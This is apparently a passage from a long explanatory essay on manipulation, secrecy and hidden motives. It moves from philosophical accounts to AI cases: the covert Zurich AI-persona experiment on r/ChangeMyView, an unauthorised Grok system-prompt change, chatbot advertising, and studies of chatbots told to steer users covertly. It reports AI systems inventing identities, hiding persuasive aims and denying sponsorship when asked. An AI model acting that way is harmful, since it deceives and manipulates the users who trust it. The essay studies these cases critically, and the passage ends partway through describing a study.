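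A defender might reply that a guilt trip hides its unfairness, even when the guilt trip itself is obvious. Janice knows that her father is making her feel guilty, but she may not see that a holiday is nothing to feel guilty about. If she did, the guilt might no longer sway her. This is the most promising reply for guilt trips, but it changes the thesis considerably, because Janice knows about the influence, who is behind it, what he wants and how it works. She has missed only that her guilt is out of proportion. Besides, people can be quite sure that they have done nothing wrong and still feel guilty. Klenk suggests that Janice would probably still cancel even if Mike admitted his motives.

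The simplest reply is that nagging and peer pressure are pressure, not manipulation. This is partly a decision about how to use the word, and it goes against ordinary speech, in which a sulking husband counts as a manipulator just as a con man does. But it is related to a respectable view, held by Rudinow, that there are two kinds of manipulation, one that works by deception and one that plays on a supposed weakness. Someone who accepts this view can still say that secrecy is the mark of the deceptive kind, but must admit that it isn't what makes manipulation manipulative in general.

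Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, then there is no manipulation whenever the target catches on. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by appealing to the buyer's pride in front of colleagues, and the buyer realises what he is doing. Klenk finds it odd that the buyer's alertness, or luck, should determine whether the salesman's act was manipulation. He also worries that if people can prevent manipulation by noticing it, they will be partly to blame when they don't, and governments will educate the public instead of regulating the manipulators.

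This objection is weaker than it looks, because deception works in the same way. If a buyer sees through a lie about a car's mileage, the seller has lied without deceiving anyone, and nobody finds that paradoxical. Susser and colleagues can likewise say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. This is why they focus on "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Blame doesn't shift to the victim either. A householder might have prevented a burglary by locking the door, but the burglar still did wrong. The counterexamples are therefore the main problem for the thesis, and nagging is probably the hardest of them to explain away.

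### Hidden influence without manipulation

Klenk discusses the converse claim, that all hidden influence is manipulation, in a footnote. A nurse assisting at an operation influences the patient, who may not notice, but the nurse isn't trying to hide anything and nobody would call this manipulation. So influence can go unnoticed without being manipulative. The example doesn't refute Susser and colleagues, who count influence as manipulation only if the influencer means to hide it.

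A slightly different nurse case is harder for them to handle. Suppose the nurse asks about the patient's holiday plans just as the needle goes in, so that the patient won't tense up. The nurse intends the patient not to notice the purpose of the question, and it works only because the patient doesn't. This is manipulation by Strudler's condition and by Susser and colleagues' definition. They could call it justified manipulation, as they do in some other cases, but they also hold that manipulation always causes a real harm that has to be weighed against its benefits, and it is hard to find a harm here.

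Their definition would be narrower if it required the manipulator to exploit a weakness. They include this requirement in their shorter article, but in the longer one they say that hiddenness is strictly the only necessary condition and that exploiting weaknesses is the means. Suppose a librarian leaves a good novel on the returns trolley, where a shy regular is sure to find it, and says nothing. She has hidden her purpose but exploited no weakness, so only the broader definition makes her a manipulator. This makes the narrower definition more plausible. It doesn't help with the nurse, though, because she exploits people's limited attention.

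### What the rival definitions make of secrecy

If secrecy doesn't define manipulation, something else has to, and the main rivals give secrecy quite different roles.

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. Ideally, beliefs are true, emotions suit the situation, and attention goes to what is relevant. Philosophers call this the trickery account because it treats deception as a special case, in which the faulty state is a belief. In Claudia Mills's version, manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill adds that the result is typically not in the manipulated person's interest.

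Mills's word "disguised" refers to concealing the quality of the reasons. The manipulator's presence and aims may be obvious. Noggle's definition doesn't require even that much concealment, and he used Satan's open temptation of Christ as an example. On the trickery account, then, an overt guilt trip can count as manipulation if the guilt is excessive. Whether it is excessive depends on whose standards apply. In 1996 Noggle used the manipulator's own standards. Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty, so by that test he hasn't manipulated her. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard because of cases like this.

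The trickery account also has trouble explaining manipulation by pressure. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, gives the example of a husband who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. He just wants her to eat, and isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, tries to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief or other faulty state of mind, while pressure induces akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. For example, a parent might think that the old phone is good enough but buy a new one to end the nagging. People can make such mistakes knowingly, so manipulation doesn't require secrecy on this account, although secrecy is a convenient way to induce mistakes.

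Shlomo Cohen, who debates Noggle in the *Journal of Practical Ethics* (2026), has questioned whether pressure always works through akrasia, and this is the weak point. A parent may calmly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. That could be a sound judgement, yet the teenager has done the same thing as before.

Klenk's own proposal, in a 2022 article, is that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, but doesn't care whether the chosen method reveals any reasons for it. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) renames this the indifference view, because "careless" suggested laziness, and manipulators often plan with great care.

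The bookshop example illustrates the indifference view most clearly. The shop's software tests hundreds of phrasings and keeps "serious readers own a copy" because that sentence sells books. If "this is short and covers the right period" had sold more, the software would have kept that instead, and the customer would have seen a good reason to buy. By Klenk's definition, the influence would be manipulative in both cases, because the software chooses phrasings without regard to whether they give customers good reasons. Klenk says the same of a politician who gives voters excellent arguments for protecting the environment only because they win votes. The view also applies to systems that have a function but no intentions, which is one reason it appeals to people who study recommender systems.

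Secrecy is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation on this view, but Klenk can explain why they so often go together. Someone who doesn't care about revealing reasons will often leave people unaware of the influence, and he thinks the covertness thesis gets this right. His concept of manipulation is very broad, though. It includes coercion, since a robber isn't trying to reveal reasons, and much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts both results and doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. He also admits that it isn't yet clear what revealing a reason involves, or how to avoid calling too much of what generative AI does manipulative. Mike is also a hard case for this view, because the fear that he and Janice's mother feel is arguably something Janice should consider, and he tells her about it repeatedly.

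On Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, it also matters whether her parents' fear really gives Janice a good reason to stay at home. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports it, manipulators intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons. As a result, the person may fail to do what they have reason to do, or may do it for the wrong reason. Renzo stresses that manipulators use their targets' reasoning rather than switching it off. His definition doesn't require secrecy, but it does require some view of which reasons count. Philosophers disagree about whether these are the reasons people actually have or the ones they believe they have.

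Cohen doubts that any definition of this sort will work. His 2025 book treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that cases count because they resemble clear examples, not because they meet a fixed set of conditions. The cases are linked by the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. The metaphor fits better the more an influence is hidden, gets into someone's head, exploits their weaknesses, has effects they don't want, or departs from what people would expect in the situation. Hiding an influence therefore makes it more manipulative, other things being equal, but an open influence can be just as manipulative if it has the other features to a greater degree. This account fits the examples well but gives little help to anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer.

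The cases of the friends who posted the articles and the teenager who wants a phone show how much the accounts differ. The table lists the verdict each account seems to imply for each case.

| Account | Friends secretly post accurate articles | Teenager openly nags for a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Covertness thesis | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Trickery | Probably not | Probably not |
| Mistake account | Probably not | Yes, if the parent acts against their better judgement |
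| Indifference view | Depends on why the friends chose the articles | Yes, if the teenager cares only about what works |
| Interference with reasons | Probably not | Depends on whether a quiet house is a good reason |
| Cluster concept | To some degree | To some degree |

### A wrong of its own, or a warning sign

Secrecy can matter morally even if it isn't part of the definition of manipulation. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem is often more important than agreeing on a definition. The readers who mistook the book sponsor for an impartial adviser lost 0.4 each on average, whether or not the sponsor counts as manipulative.

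Secrecy may be only a warning sign. Even philosophers who think manipulation can be open mostly grant that it works better when hidden, so people who hide their influence often have something to gain by it. Strudler's condition suggests asking whether the influence would have worked if the person had known about it. If a shop would sell just as many books after disclosing its commission, the concealment did little, but if sales would collapse, customers have reason to look more closely. This sign can mislead in both directions. The nurse's question might fail if the patient saw through it, even though the nurse is doing nothing sinister. Nor does openness guarantee that influence is acceptable. The philosopher Allen Wood finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them.

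The other possibility is that secrecy wrongs people in itself, perhaps because it takes away some of their control over a decision. The friends who posted the articles are a good test case, because they told no lies and wanted what you wanted. If secrecy is only a warning sign, you have no complaint against them once you have checked that the articles were accurate and relevant. But if secrecy is itself wrong, you still have a complaint, though perhaps a slight one, because they could have just talked to you.

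## When the influencer hides what they are after

The friends who posted articles about calories hid only their reason for posting them. Some philosophers think hiding an intention like this is what makes influence manipulative. Their accounts are too narrow as definitions of manipulation, but their cases help with the more practical question of when people owe one another an honest account of their motives.

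### Two accounts of hidden intent

In 2019 the philosopher Radim Belohrad argued that a manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation. On this view, someone can manipulate people who know they are being influenced, as long as those people are wrong about what the influencer wants. The customer of the bookshop clearing its warehouse was in this position. Only the influencer's actual intentions count, so an honest bookseller doesn't become a manipulator because a customer wrongly suspects a hidden motive. Belohrad also counts failed attempts as manipulation.

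Someone who pretends to have an intention they don't have gives others a false belief about their state of mind. Belohrad concludes that manipulation always involves deception and so always has something wrong with it.

Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, gives a less demanding definition. A manipulates B by trying to get B to want or do something other than what A thinks B wants or intends, using methods that "obscure and render deniable" A's intentions. A doesn't have to project a false intention, as long as A could plausibly deny the real one. In one of Whitfield's examples, a lobbying group prints its leaflets to look like utility bills so that people will pay attention to them. In another, a legislator drives two allies apart, knowing that each will then need him as a partner. Manipulation isn't wrong by definition on Whitfield's account, and he expects readers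 to disagree about which of his examples are legitimate.

Deniability depends on what the target can prove, which may be less than what they know. Suppose two parents are discussing whether to go camping, and the one who wants to go calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The other parent knows the question was meant to pressure them, but the first can say "I was only asking", and that is hard to disprove.

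### Iago, the teenager and the neighbour's shelf

Both accounts fit Shakespeare's Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while working to destroy him. Othello listens to hints about his wife because he takes them for the reluctant reports of a loyal officer. He would have dismissed the same hints from a known enemy. Iago also keeps the hints deniable by warning that his guesses may be wrong and leaving Othello to draw the conclusion.

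Neither account fits the teenager who keeps asking for a phone, since the parent knows what the teenager wants. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, discusses two replies that Belohrad makes to cases like this. One is that the test is whether manipulators could be fully open about their intentions and still succeed. But the teenager could say "I'm going to keep asking until you buy it" and still get the phone, perhaps even sooner.

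Belohrad also replies that influence which works openly is really coercion. Cohen answers with the example of drug companies, which often choose attractive people as sales representatives. Doctors know what the representatives want, and the companies evidently still find the visits profitable, but it would be absurd to say that a charming representative had coerced the doctors. Whitfield's appeal to deniability doesn't explain the teenager's case either, because a teenager who has asked for a phone forty times can't plausibly deny wanting one.

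A hidden motive can also be kind. In one of Cohen's examples, Isaac has had a stroke, and a slight remaining disability makes him feel worthless. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one when she remembers that he used to be proud of his carpentry. She asks for his help instead, and he is delighted. Isaac thinks she asked because she needs a shelf, but her main purpose is to restore his confidence.

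On Belohrad's account, Nicole both manipulated and deceived Isaac. Cohen agrees that she manipulated him but denies that she deceived him, because she did need a shelf and that is all she told him. He argues that if people had to correct every false belief about their motives, they would have to expose their inner lives to anyone they talked to, and it would be very hard to help people without hurting their pride. It is unclear whether Nicole's behavior meets Whitfield's definition, since she may have thought Isaac would be glad to build a shelf for her anyway.

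Cohen seems right about Nicole, but much depends on her motive. Suppose she asks for the shelf in the same words because she is writing a newspaper column about disabled neighbours and wants to see how Isaac copes. She still needs a shelf and says nothing false. But Isaac now has a serious complaint, because he agreed to do carpentry and would probably have refused to be material for her column. If he learned of her kind motive in the original case, he might be embarrassed, but he would have much less reason to wish he had said no.

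### When people owe others their motive

People don't have to disclose most of their motives. A shopper, for example, doesn't have to tell the hardware shop what a rope is for. Cohen adopts the philosopher Thomas Carson's idea that withholding information can be deceptive if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation that the person will provide it. Applied to motives, this idea explains why people's duty to disclose them depends on their role.

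Salespeople rarely need to disclose their motive, because customers already know it. Car buyers expect the dealer to want a sale, but they may not expect the dealer to earn five times as much on one model this week. If the dealer recommends that model as ideal for a buyer's family, the buyer will be somewhat skeptical, but probably not skeptical enough. The dealer could fix this by mentioning the bonus or by no longer posing as an adviser on what the family needs.

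A doctor who takes money from a drug company should tell patients without waiting for them to ask, even if the company's drug is the best one available. Patients expect the doctor to choose treatments for their benefit, and the profession requires it. Patients can't easily check whether the money affected the choice, and the doctor may not know either. Doctors who have had a pleasant visit from a sales representative presumably still think they are prescribing on the merits. It therefore makes more sense to require doctors to disclose the payment, which is a plain fact, than to explain their motives.

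An anonymous pamphleteer owes readers very little, despite hiding a great deal, because readers can see that the pamphlet is unsigned. They have no reason to take anything on the author's word and must judge the arguments as they stand. But if a grain importer signed a pamphlet against tariffs "A Farmer", the false name would give readers a bad reason to trust the author. They might believe what the pamphlet says about life on a farm because a farmer ought to know.

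A company that presents its assistant as impartial, even without using the word, has told users what motive to expect, which is close to making a promise. If a chat window answers questions about tax, rashes and Roman history in the same even tone, people will assume it isn't there to sell them anything. A company that profits from this trust can't fairly defend itself by saying it never promised anything.

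Relying on expectations is difficult because "expect" can refer to what people predict or to what they are entitled to. If half the doctors in a town took bribes, patients would learn to predict it, but they would still be entitled to better. That entitlement comes from the rules of the profession and from how much patients depend on their doctors. Chatbots don't belong to a profession, so what users are entitled to expect depends much more on how companies present them. It should also depend on what users rely on them for. Otherwise a company could escape the duty just by behaving badly until users learned to predict it.

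### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts on the forum to test how persuasive AI could be. They didn't tell the forum's users, its moderators or Reddit. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers later admitted breaking that rule.

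*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that the researchers, who have not made their names public, assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the first, AI models replied using only the post. In the second, another model first processed up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments to infer the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the third, the reply came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted it, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment to screen out harmful ones.

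404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the prompt for inferring these profiles falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and told the model it need not worry about ethics or privacy. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* quotes another prompt, which the researchers planned to use for writing replies. It prohibited "lying about facts and real events" but allowed the model to make up a persona and describe its past.

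The models did so freely. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a person who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One comment began with a fictional man's account of an older woman targeting him when he was 15.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. They found that 67.2 per cent referred to other people's identities or claimed one, though a mention of "teenagers" or "American tourists" was enough to count. The more important figure is the 42.9 per cent that claimed an identity in the first person, such as a race, a job or an experience. These claims were false, because an AI account has no race and no past. Jaidka and Ahmed used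 a language model to label the comments and found no systematic errors when they checked the identity labels on a sample of 100, so the percentages are probably about right.

The researchers reported that the personalised comments earned deltas 18 per cent of the time, the generic ones 17 per cent, and those from the specially trained model 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human comments. The profiles used to personalise comments were among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, but they made no clear difference. Willison points out that the gap between the AI and human comments may partly show that debaters do better when they can invent a life story than when they have to stick to their own. The results cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers excluded those that had since disappeared from the forum.

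The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still serve its purpose if members can't trust that they are talking to people. The ethics committee at the researchers' university had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers decided not to publish.

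Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports the researchers' defence. They argued that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they don't know someone is trying to persuade them, as when they meet a bad actor. They called their 10 to 15 posts a day negligible on a forum that gets about 7,000. They also said the ethics committee had approved their approach, and in their notice to the moderators they stressed that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views.

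A consent form that revealed the AI's aim would probably have changed the results, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests. But this only justifies not telling users beforehand. It doesn't explain why the researchers couldn't ask the moderators, who said they would have refused, or why the AI had to pose as a rape victim.

### What was wrong with it

People might object to at least four things about the experiment. The researchers didn't say that AI wrote the comments, let the AI claim false identities, hid their purpose, and experimented on people without consent. It helps to ask which of these would still have been wrong if every argument in the comments had been sound.

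Hiding the AI may not have made the comments more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued with participants about matters such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who thought they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. This result may not carry over to a forum whose rules ban undisclosed AI.

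The result also suggests a different objection. People argue back partly because they think they might change the other person's mind. Someone who spent an evening on a careful reply to one of these accounts had nobody to persuade. Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, compares the forum to a garden that its members had cultivated for good-faith conversation between people. They had chosen not to have this kind of exchange, and the researchers overrode that choice. This was wrong even if the accounts' arguments were sound, although the wrong was small for someone who read one comment and moved on.

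The false identities are harder to excuse. Someone can argue that paying physics teachers more would cause resentment in schools without claiming to be a teacher, and readers can assess the argument for themselves. But "I work at a shelter and I've seen this happen" is testimony, which readers believe because they think the speaker was there. If the speaker doesn't exist, one of the argument's premises is false, so the argument is unsound. The prompt distinguished lying about facts from making up a persona, but in a discussion of sexual violence, whether the speaker has suffered it is an important fact. A persona that didn't support the argument would still have been a lie, but it would have misled people about much less.

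The hidden purpose is probably the weakest of the four complaints. Everyone who comments on r/ChangeMyView is supposed to challenge the poster's view, so the immediate aim of the AI comments was obvious. The researchers hid their reason for pursuing it, which was to collect data. Ordinary members also have reasons they don't mention, since some may want deltas and others may be practising for a debating competition. Nobody on the forum expects them to disclose these reasons, and nobody has much of a complaint if their arguments are good. The researchers' purpose was different because it made the other members experimental subjects, which required their consent.

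The lack of consent is separate from the quality of the arguments. In the personalised condition, a model read the poster's history and guessed their ethnicity and politics before anyone wrote an argument. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst explains when researchers may do without consent. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, the question must be impossible to answer any other way, and the knowledge must be worth it. Researchers must tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. If the study takes place in a community, they also need permission from whoever looks after it, as they would from a school.

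Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, though she admits an ethics committee might not have foreseen this. The moderators also doubted that the study was necessary, since OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. The researchers are right that this method can't show how members react when an AI argues with them live, but that doesn't excuse them for bypassing the moderators.

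In a better version of the experiment, the moderators would agree to it, the AI would make no claims about its own life, nobody would compile profiles, and every poster would learn the truth soon afterwards and could withdraw. Members would still spend some time arguing with a machine they took for a person, and some would resent that. But it would be a much smaller wrong, and the knowledge gained might well outweigh it.

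### A company that steers its own chatbot

The Zurich researchers had to enter someone else's forum secretly, but a company that runs a chatbot can influence people through its own product. LMU's *The other side of AI safety* reports a warning from the researchers Ball and Hackemann that companies can use their choice of training data, or the system prompt, to shape the political views a chatbot expresses. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see.

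In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and that this broke company policy. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and tighten its checks on changes to them.

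People noticed the instruction because Grok brought up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. If it had slanted its answers only when users asked about South Africa, most of them would have had no reason to suspect an instruction. They would have taken the slant for the model's reading of the evidence, which is what they wanted. Publishing system prompts makes such an instruction harder to hide, but it wouldn't reveal a slant that came from the training data.

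It is wrong to steer a chatbot towards a political view while letting people think they are getting a disinterested answer. The steering isn't wrong in itself. A party newspaper does something similar, and its readers know which party it supports. A company could likewise announce that its chatbot argues for the owner's politics.

### Whose intent a chatbot carries

Belohrad and Whitfield developed their accounts for people like Iago, who hides his own intentions. A chatbot's hidden aim could come from the developer that trains the model, the operator that deploys it and writes the system prompt, or conceivably the model itself.

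In the r/ChangeMyView experiment, the hidden aim belonged to the researchers who operated the models. They used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but there is no sign that these companies knew about the experiment. As Jaidka and Ahmed note, OpenAI's usage policies required that people be told when they were interacting with an automated system. The models did not decide to conduct an experiment either. They made up the life stories, but the researchers had allowed them to and had reviewed each comment before it appeared, so the researchers are responsible for the lies.

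xAI both develops and operates Grok, yet on its own explanation the intent behind the South Africa replies wasn't the company's. It belonged to whoever changed the prompt. This matters for deciding whom to blame, but it made little difference to users, who had no way of knowing whether they were hearing from the company, one employee or the model. The company still has to answer for what happened, much as a newspaper has to answer for a false story that one of its staff slips into print. It controlled the system prompt, and users were relying on it to prevent such things.

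A slant can also be unintended. Suppose a model favours one side of a dispute because most of its training data did, and the developer hasn't noticed. In *When Does Influence Become Manipulation?*, Yoldaş argues that AI propaganda is a problem for accounts of manipulation that depend on hidden motives, because algorithms can target and persuade people without any identifiable agent meaning to deceive them. Yoldaş prefers an account close to Klenk's indifference view. That account covers some cases where nobody means to deceive, but Yoldaş still describes the influence as intentional, and nobody intended the slant in this example.

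Such a model seems to have an undisclosed rule but no hidden intent. Its users may lose just as much by trusting it as the readers who mistook a sponsor for an impartial adviser, but nobody is concealing anything from them until somebody finds the slant. If the developer discovers it and says nothing because it suits the company, the slant becomes the developer's own hidden aim, even though nobody there put it into the model. A developer that avoids testing for slants so that it won't find any isn't much better.

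Whether a model could have a hidden aim depends on whether it can have intentions, which philosophers dispute. If it can, a model that disguised its aim from users would fit Belohrad's description as well as Iago does. If it can't, a model that behaved the same way would still leave users in Othello's position, misjudging every answer because they were wrong about what produced it. In either case, the people who train and test the model are best placed to detect this behavior, and users are entitled to expect them to check for it.

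## Chatbots that promote something without saying so

A promotion that answers the user's question is much harder to spot than Grok's remarks about South Africa were. Someone who asks a chatbot for a good history of Rome expects it to recommend a book, and a paid recommendation can look just like an honest one.

### Advertising next to the answer

Several large chatbots now carry advertising, and the companies that run them promise to label it. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see an ad below an answer, separate from it and labelled as sponsored. On its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the answers.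 It also says that the ads run on separate systems, the chat model has no access to them unless a user shares one, and they don't appear near conversations about health or politics.

The intent behind an ad like this is barely hidden, because users can see that it is an ad and who is selling to them. They know less about how it reached them. OpenAI's system uses the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, past chats and saved memories. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model infers what a user wants over several turns of conversation. Users can look up why they are seeing an ad, but they are unlikely to know which of their remarks made them look ready to buy.

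Google places its ads closer to the answer. Its AI Mode replies to search queries in prose, and Google is extending ads there to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. It promises to label them clearly (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). In one test, the ads look like ordinary AI Mode replies with the word "Sponsored" above them (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*). Another test seems to mix paid and unpaid products under the heading "All products". Schwartz, who reports on search engines, couldn't tell from the screenshots whether those products were ads (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*). Google is also preparing to bring ads to its Gemini app (Adegbola, 2026, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*).

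Users can't tell from a label on an ad whether the answer above it is independent. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that many ChatGPT users thought they had seen paid placements in answers even before OpenAI's ad test began. OpenAI has promised to keep paid placements out of answers, but users have no easy way to check. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) cites reports of mental health apps whose prompts told the model to promote drug sales, with no sign to users that this was advertising.

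### Choosing a book from a chatbot with a sponsor

Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University have tested a case very close to the book sponsor example. In the two experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular eBook readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books suited people no better than the others did. People choosing freely would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time, and anything above that measures steering.

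Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones. A third did the same, but participants saw a warning beforehand that it would promote some books, and each of those books had a "Sponsored" label. The last had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

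| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books placed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books placed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect. The result for search could be due to chance, and the chatbot that only changed the order did not do reliably better than search. Chatbots therefore swayed people when instructed to persuade them, not simply by talking with them. All five models were about equally persuasive. The warning and labels made a difference of 5.7 points, which is small enough to be chance.

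The detection scores are easy to misread because they combine how many people noticed bias with how accurately they identified the sponsored books. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said no scored zero. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. In the persuasion condition, 22.3 per cent of people reported bias and their average score was about 80 per cent, so the average across everyone was 17.9 per cent. Most people suspected nothing, but those who did suspect something were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting.

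In the labelled condition, a participant could see every label, still think the chatbot had been fair, and score zero, so the 35.1 per cent is not the share of people who saw the labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many people noticed the label without connecting it to how the chatbot argued. The chatbot occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The models rarely made claims that the catalogue contradicted. Besides giving unsponsored books caveats and flat descriptions, they mostly tied the sponsored books to the reader's tastes. They also added plausible-sounding praise that nothing in the catalogue supported.

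Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no reliable difference between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book hardly changed among people who had used search, but it fell by 3.2 points among those whose chatbot had only changed the order and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions. Since about a third of people had first kept their book, a drop of 5 points means that roughly one in seven of them gave it up after the disclosure.

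Salvi and colleagues put more weight on the other six. They argue that people would have readily given up their books if the chatbot had merely pressured them, so it must have created real interest. That may be true, but the test is weak. In every condition, most people gave up a book for a dollar when the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so they can't have wanted it much. Nobody had read the books yet either. The experiment shows that a hidden sponsor can redirect choices, but not how much worse off the readers were.

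It may also overstate how far real shoppers would go along. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up online, but a careful buyer might do so. However, a real sponsor could match its books to the readers most likely to want them, which might work better than picking books at random.

### Why the concealed version sold less

Nobody told participants in the ordinary persuasion condition about the sponsored books either, so the lower figure for concealed persuasion doesn't show that people respond better to honesty. The two conditions differed in how the chatbot behaved, because a model instructed to avoid notice has to hold back.

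The models held back in the concealed condition. They wrote 29 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, compared with 67 more in the ordinary persuasion condition. They also made fewer appeals to the reader's tastes and largely stopped giving the alternatives perfunctory descriptions. Statistically, changes in wording like these account for about 90 per cent of the gap in persuasion. Concealment therefore seems to have reduced sales by limiting what the chatbot could say. Openness itself made little difference in the comparison that tests it, between 61.2 and 55.5 per cent.

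### Hidden ads and hidden aims in other conversations

Chatbots can also promote products in conversations that have nothing to do with shopping. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that guessed users' interests, background and personality from what they typed and worked matching products into its replies. They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality and set them tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Participants got either no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or the stronger GPT-4o.

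Most participants who were shown ads noticed products or brands in the replies, but many didn't think of them as advertising. One assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of those shown an ad label didn't notice it. With GPT-4o, participants rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads, partly because some mistook the advertisers' links for references. These participants misunderstood the rule the chatbot was following, just like the readers who thought the book sponsor was impartial.

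People who became suspicious mostly questioned the chatbot instead of clicking on the label. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. The participant called this a lie, and also complained of being misled by something "technically true". Either way, denying that there is a sponsor when someone asks directly is worse than not mentioning one. In another case, the chatbot drafted a cover letter in which a teacher praised the design tool Canva. If the participant had sent it, an employer would have read an advertisement presented as the applicant's own opinion.

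Tang and Shin (2026), two of the study's researchers, conclude in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising that manipulates people. The study is good evidence that people miss the ads. It is much weaker evidence that the ads changed what people would buy, because each group had only about 30 members, only seven participants in total clicked a link, and the study involved no purchases.

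In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied hidden aims that are bad for the user. They gave 233 participants imaginary decisions about money or personal troubles, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI agents and rated them again. One agent was neutral, one had a hidden objective of steering people towards a harmful option, and one had the same objective plus a set of established psychological tactics.

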